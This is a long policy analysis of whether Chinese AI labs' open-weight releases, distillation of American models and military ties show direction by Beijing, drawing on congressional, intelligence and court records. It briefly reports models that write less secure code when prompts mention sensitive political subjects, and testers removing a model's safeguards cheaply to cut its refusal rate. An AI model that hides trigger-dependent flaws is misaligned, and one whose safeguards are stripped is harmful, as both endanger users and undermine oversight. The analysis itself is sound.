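Researchers at a state academy have described an approach that combines "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Even researchers employed by the state can describe a strategy without having any say in it, however incriminating the wording sounds. In another Chinese text of this sort, *China's AI Gambit*, Liu (2025) presented open-source technology as a way for Chinese AI to "go global" in the face of American tariffs and export controls. The article appeared in June 2025, five months after R1,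 when the labs were already doing what it recommended.

The chairmen also write that leading developers sustain heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. This is support rather than direction, and a short annex to the report covers it. Losses alone are weak evidence of direction, since American AI companies have also run up large losses with private money. It would be stronger evidence if the Chinese investors had made cheap or open models a condition of their funding.

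The last piece of evidence is that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Imposing such restrictions against a lab's wishes would be compulsion. The chairmen see them as the second half of a plan to make foreigners dependent on Chinese models and then tighten the terms. But Beijing's deliberations would look much the same if the labs had opened their models for their own reasons and Beijing had only later begun to wonder whether they were giving away too much.

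The joint report's account of how the labs caught up also conflicts with the one in the commission's own staff paper. In their third finding, the committees say much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Luong gives more credit to the efficient designs that scarce computing power encouraged, some of which the whole industry now uses. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent" and cites the labs' published research among the evidence for real innovation.

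The Select Committee had also heard a different view of Beijing's aims. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers was "not to achieve AGI". If so, a lab trying to build AGI has gone beyond what the state asked for.

### Why a lab gives its models away

Companies have good commercial reasons to release a model openly, especially if they are behind. A popular free model quickly makes an unknown lab known, and Luong writes that this helped Moonshot and MiniMax find staff, investors and customers. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the price doubled on the first day. Labs can also build on each other's models instead of paying to train everything from scratch, as DeepSeek did when it made a smaller reasoning model out of one of Alibaba's. Chinese customers are reluctant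 to pay for software, so a lab that opens its model gives up less revenue at home than an American lab would.

Liang doesn't think openness hurts DeepSeek. According to CIGI's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, he argues that anyone can download a frontier model, but few can run it well and even fewer can run it cheaply, and that the company keeps the skill and computing power.

Demand doesn't require a plan either. Meinhardt and colleagues found that users took up DeepSeek's models because they were free, adaptable, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, so subsidised Chinese electricity and computing can't be why its running costs are low. Those subsidies may have made the model cheaper to train, but Alibaba would still have had to decide to give it away.

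The Chinese state promoted open-source software long before AI Plus, so the order of events gives the commercial explanation only limited support. The state paid for a Linux-based alternative to Windows in the early 2000s, and its 2017 AI plan encouraged open-source platforms. Open Chinese models already outnumbered closed ones in 2023, two years before AI Plus, which suggests that the labs moved first. But a founder who released an open model that year could be fairly sure that officials would approve, so the state may have had some influence on the decision without saying anything to the lab.

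In the United States, Meta released its Llama models openly for years while it was trying to catch up with OpenAI. It then moved towards closed models, reportedly in part because Chinese labs were learning from Llama. Both decisions can be explained without a government strategy. In 2025 the Trump administration declared open models critical to American leadership, and the two chairmen now want a national effort to produce more of them, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported. If Congress funds that effort, American open-weight models will also have the backing of "state policy and capital", the phrase the joint report uses about China.

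The committees see a further sign of strategy in the labs' new licences, some of which require large commercial users to negotiate their own agreements. They call this the "monetization phase". But investors would expect the same of any company that has given its product away for two years.

State and commercial motives can coexist. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) finds several independent reasons for the labs' openness, including state-led investment and a long-term effort to spread Chinese cloud services. The researchers expect the state to start restricting releases around late 2028, once foreign users depend on Chinese models and the domestic market has consolidated. The labs' reaction would then be evidence of their motives, since those that had opened their models for profit would have reason to resist or bargain.

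So far, the evidence shows that the state encourages open release and that the companies have their own reasons to want it. Calling open release "a deliberate PRC strategy" implies that Beijing planned something it may only have approved.

### The comparison with Huawei and DJI

The chairmen begin their foreword with three earlier cases in which, they write, "the warning came early" and "the response came far too late." In 2012, the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from the Chinese telecom companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The drone maker DJI then became a supplier to American police forces, farmers and power companies before the government restricted new foreign models in December 2025.

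Their argument about AI has the same steps, and the commission's reports and *DeepSeek Unmasked* share most of them:

1. Chinese models are cheap and good enough, so American companies adopt them.
2. The models spread into systems from which they are hard to remove.
3. The companies that make them answer to Beijing.
4. Beijing can turn this dependence against the United States.
5. Washington should therefore act before the dependence becomes too deep.

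Solid evidence supports the first step. Bot Mutiny cites the joint report as finding that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over a year.

The second claim is only partly true. An open-weight model can pass from product to product under new names, and the Anysphere case shows that customers may not know which model they are using. But replacing a model is often easy, and it doesn't require work on physical equipment such as phone masts. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

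The third step makes this an argument about state direction, and it has the weakest public evidence. That evidence consists of laws that apply to every organisation in China, policies that favour what the labs were doing anyway, state money whose conditions are mostly unknown, and, in DeepSeek's case, an address and a former professor. The laws establish that Beijing could compel a lab, but not that the labs are under closer control than any other Chinese business.

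The comparison with Huawei fits least well at the fourth step. A telecom supplier stays connected to its equipment through maintenance and updates, but a company that downloads a model can run it without further contact with the developer. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of data going straight to China, IANS reported. Beijing could hold back the next version, but it couldn't switch off the one Airbnb already has. The only harm the chairmen describe in the three earlier cases is the cost of removing the products. They don't mention an occasion when Beijing used the equipment for spying or sabotage.

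A downloaded model could still serve a foreign government's interests, but only through behaviour built in during training. The joint report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This finding deserves more attention than the location of DeepSeek's office, because nobody has to send such a model instructions and an ordinary test might never include the words that trigger the behaviour. The behaviour could be deliberate, or it could be a side effect of training the models to avoid those subjects.

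Other dangers in the report come from open weights themselves. Testers removed most of the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model for about $4,400, which cut its refusal rate for dangerous requests from about 95% to between 3 and 6%. An equally capable American open-weight model would have the same problem.

The report also has a classified annex, and the committees received classified briefings. Either could contain evidence that Beijing gave orders to a lab, though there is some reason to doubt it. The security agencies behind September's advisory on distillation have access to secret intelligence, and they said at most that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. If they had proof that Beijing gave the orders, they could have said so without revealing how they knew.

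### Acting before there is proof

The committees have a serious reply, which is that proof of Beijing's command over a lab would be in internal messages and party records that foreigners may never see. A government that insists on such proof will wait for years while the models spread and become harder to trace. The market won't solve the problem either, because companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost", as Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Acting too early would make some companies pay more for their software, while acting too late could leave a hostile state's product inside the power grid.

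This argument is convincing for sensitive uses. The operator of a water system has reason for caution if a lab might one day receive an order it can't refuse and a flaw in its model would be hard to find, even if the lab doesn't take orders every week. Several of the joint report's 12 recommendations follow from this. The committees want a standard for recording where models come from, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on them in federal systems and in the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. These would be sensible precautions even if every Chinese lab were entirely private.

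An argument about what Beijing could do doesn't show that developers already answer to it, or that it planned the release of their models. The chairmen make this stronger claim in their foreword, although most of their recommendations depend only on what Beijing could do.

The weaker claim also applies to the United States. In June 2026, an order from Washington led Anthropic to disable two of its newest models. A European hospital that followed the chairmen's reasoning would have to worry about its American suppliers too. If its only concern were a foreign government cutting off a model overnight, a downloaded copy of Qwen would be the safer choice.

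## What US intelligence agencies assert

US intelligence analysts use standard terms for probability. Under a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 US intelligence agencies, "likely" and "probably" both mean a 55 to 80% chance, and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99%. Analysts can also state their confidence in a judgement, based on the quality of their evidence. Readers will take a sentence without any such wording as a statement of fact.

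The chance that a "likely" judgement is wrong is between one in five and almost one in two, and anyone who quotes the judgement without the word "likely" leaves out that uncertainty.

### The threat assessments of 2025 and 2026

The agencies publish an Annual Threat Assessment every spring. In ODNI's *ATA 2025 Unclassified Report* (2025), which came out two months after DeepSeek's R1, they judged that China "almost certainly has a multifaceted, national-level strategy" to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. China's 2017 AI plan had already established that a strategy existed and named that target year, so the agencies had to infer only that China meant to displace the United States.

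That judgement is about the government's aims. Companies can ignore a national strategy, follow it for the money or carry it out under orders.

Earlier on the same page, the agencies state as fact that China is combining a whole-of-government approach with "state direction of the private sector" to become a science and technology superpower. They attached a probability to a strategy that Beijing had largely published, but not to this claim about companies, which many China scholars dispute.

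The agencies' claim about state direction covers all of science and technology, from energy to quantum computing, and they don't define "direction". They could mean that subsidies steer companies or that ministries command them. The accompanying evidence is mostly about money. They write that the Chinese government is investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, microelectronics, biotechnology and other priorities, in addition to private funding.

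In the next assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) kept the 2030 aim but wrote much less about Chinese AI.

| Subject | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The 2030 aim | China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States | China "aims to displace" the United States, with no probability word |
| Companies | "State direction of the private sector" across science and technology | No mention of direction in the AI passage or the overview of China |
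| Government money | Hundreds of billions of dollars for priority technologies | "Government funding" as one of four strengths, with talent, data and foreign partnerships |
| Theft | Among the means by which China advances its technology | Not in the AI passage |
| Military use | The armed forces "probably" plan to use language models for deception and fake news | AI in warfare generally, with no specific claim about China |

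The 2026 wording supports a claim of state support but not one of state direction. The agencies may have left out direction because they changed their view, but the assessment's format and timing could also explain the omission. They arranged the assessment by topic and gave Chinese AI only two sentences. They also wrote it when relations were better, and noted that Beijing was giving priority to a "productive, stable economic relationship" with Washington. The omission is therefore weak evidence of a new view, though the older document supports a claim of state direction more clearly.

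### The advisory on distillation

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint warning to American AI companies, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models since at least late 2024. They wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to the scale of these campaigns and to the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

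The agencies state the distillation as fact but qualify their claim that the Chinese government knew about it. They write in the summary that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and later "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". If they were using US intelligence's standard probability scale, they saw a 20 to 45% chance that Beijing didn't know. They may not have applied the scale strictly, because CISA is not an intelligence agency and the document is a security warning, not an intelligence assessment.

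Officials could have been aware of the distillation without paying for it, encouraging it or ordering it. The agencies also describe distillation as the core of the companies' own development strategy.

When the agencies believe the Chinese state is behind an activity, they say so. In the 2025 assessment, they called Volt Typhoon, a series of intrusions into American infrastructure, "the PRC's [People's Republic of China's] campaign". In the distillation advisory, they attribute a comparable list of activities to companies.

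Neither of the agencies' two phrases gives a date, so even a claim that Beijing was aware means little. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly accused Chinese companies earlier in the year. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the accusation against Moonshot, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It would therefore have been surprising if Beijing had not known by September. It would be more informative to learn whether officials knew in late 2024.

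Some of the advisory's other dates are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek used a dozen American models to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek kept updating both models, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the period they give. These inconsistencies are a reason to treat the advisory's details with caution, but they don't refute its main accusation, which OpenAI and Anthropic support from their own records.

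### How "companies" became "China"

The distillation accusation has tended to broaden as others repeated it. In an April 2026 memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China". The headline of the Reuters story about the memo, reposted as *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*, named the country itself. Official wording varied in the same way, with a State Department cable referring to "Chinese companies" and a Senate hearing subtitled "China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation". Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai cite both the cable and the hearing as examples of how Washington has used the distillation issue.

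News outlets treated the September advisory similarly. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) included the phrase about government awareness in the article but not in the headline. CyberScoop called distillation a critical part of "China's AI industrial policy", which implies a government policy, whereas the agencies had written about the companies' development strategy.

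On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Bessent may not have been referring to the advisory, and "the Chinese" could mean companies, the government or both. Ten weeks later, the two House chairmen wrote in their joint report that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". The advisory doesn't support that claim, though the chairmen may have had other evidence for it.

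Most people who use "China" as shorthand probably don't mean to say who gives the orders. But a reader who sees "China" in a headline and "state direction" in an older intelligence report could easily infer that the state gave the orders.

Beijing's replies don't show who was in charge either. The Commerce Ministry called distillation "a neutral technical means" that American companies also use, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Most governments would defend important companies against foreign sanctions, whether or not they had known beforehand what the companies were doing.

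### How much of the progress comes from distillation

Reuters published the fullest account of the dispute in November 2026, after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne's version, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), reports that US Commerce Department officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting in cases of intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

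A US official familiar with the talks said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Both sides have an interest in how they explain Chinese labs catching up. Copying would make the American chip controls look less like a failure, while good engineering would be to the labs' credit.

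DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens of output from American models would be less than 0.1 per cent of the total. That small share could still matter, because developers often use such data late in training, when a few good examples can make a large difference. Reuters found a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models.

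The agencies write that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but the release dates suggest that this data played a limited role. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had to disable it for more than two weeks of that month. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so it had at most a few weeks to use Fable 5 while it was publicly available. That is enough time to improve a model but hardly enough to build one. Moonshot may have relied on older Claude and GPT models before that, as the agencies also allege.

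The evidence of dependence is better for Z.ai. The company planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The same story, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), also reports that Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime. Z.ai credits a new design with making GLM-5.4 as good as models about three or four times its size, which is some evidence for the other view.

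Some of the engineering is also visible. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes how Moonshot trained a reasoning model to work with less precise numbers, which makes it faster and cheaper to run. It also acknowledges that distillation may account for some of the Chinese models' performance.

It seems safer to describe distillation as one factor among several, though it may be a large one for some labs. If it was the main reason the gap narrowed, the gap should widen over the next year as American companies get better at preventing it. But the US government also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres from 19 November, so a slowdown in 2027 could have either cause.

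### What distillation says about state direction

A company that is behind, short of chips and under pressure to cut costs has a strong incentive to distil a competitor's model, even without direction from the state. The agencies themselves write that distillation makes development much faster and cheaper. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that its attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

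Western labs also train their models on the outputs of Chinese ones, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox* by Sequoia Capital, which invests in the industry. Many Chinese developers publish their models under permissive licences, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competitors. That difference matters to whether the Chinese companies broke the rules, but it does not show whether the state told them to.

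Reuters found Chinese government documents that promote distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in factories, but they don't instruct companies to distil American models. A manufacturer can follow this advice by shrinking a large Chinese model into a small one. The documents are therefore much stronger evidence that the state steers companies towards distillation in general than that it steers them towards distilling Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

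Six companies could probably have done the same thing at about the same time without a common order, since they had the same shortage of chips and the same few American models to learn from. The campaigns also seem to have spread gradually. The agencies trace DeepSeek's to late 2024 and Moonshot's to mid-2025, and most of what they describe at the other four companies happened from late 2025 onwards. This looks more like companies copying a successful competitor than carrying out a plan, although the dates may partly reflect when the Americans noticed.

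Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) reports that ByteDance's founder forbade researchers to distil rival models in 2023, before American retaliation was much of a worry. The policy caused intense debate inside the company, and other developers have since overtaken its best models. If Beijing had ordered the leading labs to distil American models, ByteDance could hardly have refused for three years without consequences. This suggests that the companies decided for themselves whether to distil, although it is only one reported case and Beijing could have given the order to some companies and not others.

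The American theory of distillation is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a state-directed industry. If Chinese models caught up mainly by copying, state investment and national plans explain less of their success. Both ideas could hold if Beijing organised the copying, but the three agencies claimed only that it probably knew about it.

Better evidence might come from Beijing's response to American pressure. A grant that required a lab to distil American models would show steering, and an order to keep distilling them against the lab's wishes would show compulsion. An order to stop would also show compulsion, if Beijing acted on what its officials said in Chengdu and a lab gave up a profitable practice as a result.

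## Chinese AI companies as military proxies

In their September advisory, the security agencies accused six Chinese labs of copying American models, but not of helping China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Other US officials say that Chinese AI companies do help the PLA. The US government also keeps two lists that people often take as proof of such help, though a company can get onto either list without ever having worked for the Chinese military.

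### Military-civil fusion

Much of the American suspicion comes from "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of moving technology and resources between civilian and military users. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and became head of a new party commission to oversee it in 2017. On paper, private companies can bid for military contracts, and the armed forces share research and facilities with civilian industry. Officials promote the exchange through investment funds, common technical standards and special industrial zones.

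President Trump's November 2020 executive order described the policy more harshly, as a strategy by which Beijing compels civilian companies to support its military and intelligence work, according to the summary in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021). The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, similarly claimed in 2026 that China can put its technology sector to work for its military "tomorrow" while the United States "has to pass a bill first". But Washington already has the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic.

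Some China specialists think Americans mistake the goals of China's military-civil fusion policy for its results. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued this in a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They wrote that the policy had been hindered by entrenched state-owned defence companies and a procurement system that outsiders found hard to enter.

Newer evidence suggests that private companies are entering the military market. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and their institutes still led, but many smaller private companies had won contracts too. Most of these companies are not frontier labs, and the period studied ends just before DeepSeek released R1.

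The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since the policy can fall well short of what Xi wants and still bring a useful AI system to a particular army unit. The claim that companies are compelled to take part is harder to reconcile with how the policy works. Beijing offers them subsidies, awards and cheap premises to participate, which it would need less if it could simply order them to.

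### What the two lists require

The Commerce Department's Entity List limits what sellers may send to the companies on it. The Pentagon's 1260H list, named after a section of a 2021 defence law, limits what the US government may buy from the companies on that list.

| | Entity List | 1260H list |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury | The defence secretary or deputy secretary |
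| Test | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that a company acts against US national security or foreign policy interests, or may well do so | The company operates directly or indirectly in the United States and has one of many possible ties to the Chinese military, security services or certain government bodies |
| Main effect | Sellers need a licence to supply it with goods or technology that US export rules cover | The Pentagon may not sign contracts with it |

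The test for adding a company to the Entity List doesn't mention the military, but being listed can have severe effects. In the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), for example, Commerce required a licence to send a group of Chinese companies anything covered by its export rules, and told its officials to refuse applications by default.

The 1260H test is about "Chinese military companies", but Congress gave that term a very wide meaning. The current wording is in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). One route onto the list covers companies that belong to the PLA, act for it or are "affiliated with" it. The same route covers ties to the police, the intelligence ministry and three government bodies:

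- MIIT, the industry ministry
- SASAC, which holds the central government's shares in state-owned companies
- SASTIND, which oversees defence research

Since December 2024, "affiliated with" has meant "in close formal or informal association". A large technology company can hardly avoid dealing with MIIT, so whether it counts as affiliated depends largely on how the Pentagon interprets "close".

A company can also qualify as a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base" if it is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), has an address in a military-civil fusion zone, or holds an official award such as "Little Giant", which the government gives to promising specialised firms. The Pentagon cited that award when it listed the robot maker Unitree in June 2026.

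The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), which favours a hard line on China, oversimplifies the list. Its *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026) says the listed companies support Beijing's military-civil fusion programme. The Pentagon did not find this of Tencent, which it listed under the first route alone.

A 1260H listing at first mainly affected a company's reputation, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Congress has since added penalties. The Pentagon has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies since 30 June 2026, and from 2027 it may not buy their products through third parties. It also may not deal with contractors whose lobbyists work for a listed company. The list grew from 134 companies in 2025 to 188 in 2026, according to Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List*.

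The Pentagon's 1260H list does not bar American companies from selling chips to the companies on it. The Cipher Brief reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Tencent had been on the list for more than a year.

### The stated reasons

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is the only one of the eight leading developers that is clearly on the Entity List. The US Department of Commerce added it and nine related companies in January 2025, days before R1 came out. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) that the companies had advanced China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It named no contract, military unit or weapon. Zhipu replied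 that the decision had no factual basis.

That explanation could mean that Zhipu built systems for the PLA, or that it did research the PLA found useful. The second reading would fit any lab that publishes good work. Two months later, Commerce also gave military reasons for adding the Beijing Academy of AI (the state research institute) and several units of the server maker Inspur.

The Pentagon first put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, without a public explanation. Tencent called this a mistake and said it was neither a military company nor a military supplier. Congress had by then told the Pentagon to publish its reasons, and the Pentagon did so in the next list, the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). The only reason it gives for listing Tencent is that the company is "indirectly affiliated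 with the PLA".

The table shows where the main AI companies stand.

| Company | Entity List | 1260H list of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | Apparently not | No |
| Alibaba | Apparently not | Yes, for indirect affiliation with SASAC and affiliation with MIIT |
| Baidu | Apparently not | Yes, for the same reasons as Alibaba |
| Tencent | Apparently not | Yes, for indirect affiliation with the PLA |
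| Inspur | Yes | Yes, for affiliation with MIIT, SASAC and SASTIND |

Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and ByteDance are not on the 1260H list either. DeepSeek's absence is the most surprising, since it is the start-up that officials have accused most openly of helping the PLA. A separate law passed by Congress bans the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek's models.

The Pentagon's published reasons for listing Alibaba and Baidu refer to an industry ministry and a body that holds shares in state-owned companies, but not to the armed forces. The Pentagon may know more than it published, because the law allows it to keep part of its evidence secret. But citing the public entry as proof that Alibaba works for the PLA goes beyond what the Pentagon wrote.

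Diplomacy also appears to have affected the timing. Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026) reports that the Pentagon published a list including Alibaba and Baidu on 13 February 2026 and withdrew it almost immediately, without explanation, while Trump was preparing to visit China. Trump went to Beijing in May, and both companies were back on the list in June. A company's absence from the list is therefore only weak evidence that officials have no concerns about it.

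### The listings in court

Chinese companies have challenged several listings, which has forced the Pentagon to show some of its evidence. In the first important case, in March 2021, Xiaomi won an injunction against a listing under an older law. The Pentagon's two-page justification contained two facts: MIIT had honoured Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, as an outstanding builder of "Socialism with Chinese Characteristics", and the company planned to invest in 5G and AI, which modern armed forces use.

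The judge found nothing connecting these facts to the conclusion, and noted that the Pentagon had misquoted the law. The Pentagon agreed to take Xiaomi off the list that May, according to *US Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List* (2021). Xiaomi, which now makes strong AI models, isn't on the 2026 list. A company in its position might find it harder to win today because Congress has since made some official awards grounds for listing.

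The Pentagon did better in court in 2025, when Judge Paul Friedman upheld its listings of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and then of the drone maker DJI. DJI forbids military use of its drones, but soldiers in Ukraine had been flying modified ones. Ha (2025), in *DJI loses lawsuit over classification as Chinese military company*, quotes the judge: "Whether or not DJI's policies prohibit military use is irrelevant." If a civilian product that soldiers adapt can count as a contribution to China's defence industry, a licence that bans military use may not protect a lab that releases an open-weight model.

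Both rulings met setbacks on appeal in August 2026. In DJI's case, the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's evidence that the company had received help from China's "military industrial planning apparatus". The evidence, described in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), was that the NDRC, the economic planning commission, had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status that brings tax breaks and subsidies. The NDRC also has a role in planning for wartime mobilisation. It had given 1,636 companies the same status. DJI argued that these included Volkswagen and Nissan, but the court replied that the Pentagon didn't have to investigate every similar company before listing one.

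The appeals court, however, sent the finding that DJI "contributes" to the defence industry back to Friedman. The Pentagon had blacked out all of its explanation except the heading, and Friedman had filled the gap with arguments from the government's lawyers and information from other sections of the Pentagon's report. The court neither confirmed nor rejected his view that DJI's ban on military use was irrelevant.

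Four days later the same court ruled for Hesai on other grounds. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) requires the Pentagon to show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply before making a listing final. The judges left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrects its procedure.

The Pentagon listed WuXi AppTec, a drug-research company, on the same day as Alibaba. It said SASAC indirectly owned part of WuXi because a state-owned aviation group held 5.32% of the company through a fund. In fact, 5.32% was the share of the fund's own money invested in WuXi. WuXi calculated that the fund had paid roughly $200,000 for about 0.001% of the company.

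The Pentagon also said WuXi had run studies with universities under SASTIND's supervision and with a PLA hospital. The Pentagon's source was a Chinese government table of drug trials that listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. The same table listed the University of Michigan in a more prominent role, so the judge said the Pentagon's logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company. He blocked the listing in August.

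These mistakes are a good reason not to trust a one-line explanation, since the one for WuXi looked just as authoritative until the company sued and saw the basis for it. They don't show that the Pentagon was wrong about Alibaba.

Alibaba sued in June. It denies any military ties and says it builds its products for retail, logistics and business customers. In October it won an injunction, but only against the rule on lobbyists. Baptista and Chen (2026) note in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* that Alibaba remains on the list while it continues its case.

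Even a final ruling might not establish whether a company takes orders from the PLA. Courts defer heavily to the government on national security and ask only whether a reasonable person could accept its evidence. A company can lose because it took an ordinary subsidy, or win because officials misread a web page.

### The accusations against DeepSeek and Alibaba

Officials have made more serious claims outside the lists. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official said this support went beyond letting the PLA use its open models and included technology services for PLA research institutions. The official also said that procurement records of the PLA and of organisations linked to the defence industry mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. DeepSeek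 didn't respond to Reuters' questions about this, and Reuters couldn't verify the records.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 on a White House memo that drew on declassified intelligence. The memo alleged that Alibaba helped the Chinese military with operations against targets in the United States and gave the authorities access to customers' data, such as internet addresses and payment records. The newspaper couldn't verify the allegations. Alibaba called them "complete nonsense".

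If the memo is right, it is puzzling that the Pentagon's entry for Alibaba seven months later did not cite affiliation with the PLA. That would have been the obvious reason to give, and the Pentagon gave it for Tencent. Secrecy is only a partial explanation, because the Pentagon made the claim about Tencent without revealing any evidence. It may have doubted that the intelligence on Alibaba would hold up in court, or it may have chosen grounds that were easier to prove.

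### Downloads, sales and orders

Accounts of military AI in China often do not distinguish between the PLA downloading an open-weight model, a company selling the PLA a product or service, and a company working under the PLA's orders.

A military can download an openly released AI model without the lab's involvement, and the lab may never learn of it. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers with links to the PLA had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Meta's Llama model. Meta's licence prohibited this, and nobody concluded that Meta worked for the Chinese military. According to an FDD analysis cited by The Cipher Brief, DeepSeek has become part of the PLA's effort to modernise its health care. But military hospitals can run DeepSeek's models without the company's help, so their use of the models does not by itself show that DeepSeek works for the PLA.

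Most of the public procurement evidence is hard to interpret because a tender that names a model doesn't necessarily lead to a contract with its developer. An army unit might ask for a server that can run DeepSeek and buy it from a hardware company. In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. DeepSeek was also spreading quickly through civilian government offices at the time, so the difference may largely reflect its popularity.

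The figure of more than 150 mentions has the same weakness, and it covers a wider group of buyers. A much smaller number of contracts naming DeepSeek as the seller would be better evidence, as would invoices for adapting a model to a military task or records of DeepSeek's engineers working at a PLA institute. The State Department official alleged this kind of direct involvement in the claim about technology services, but published nothing to support it.

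If DeepSeek did sell such services, it would be a military supplier in the ordinary sense, as Anthropic was before its dispute with the Pentagon. Washington has good reason to worry more about companies that supply a rival's armed forces than about those that supply its own. But a company can sell to an army for business reasons without giving the army any say over its research.

Zhipu may have closer ties to the PLA. The November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee includes an annex of less than a page on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, which is responsible for network warfare. The force would have an obvious use for Zhipu's newest model, which US government testers called the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. But the force could download the model like anyone else, so using it would not show a relationship with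 Zhipu in the way that custom work or access to a model before its release would.

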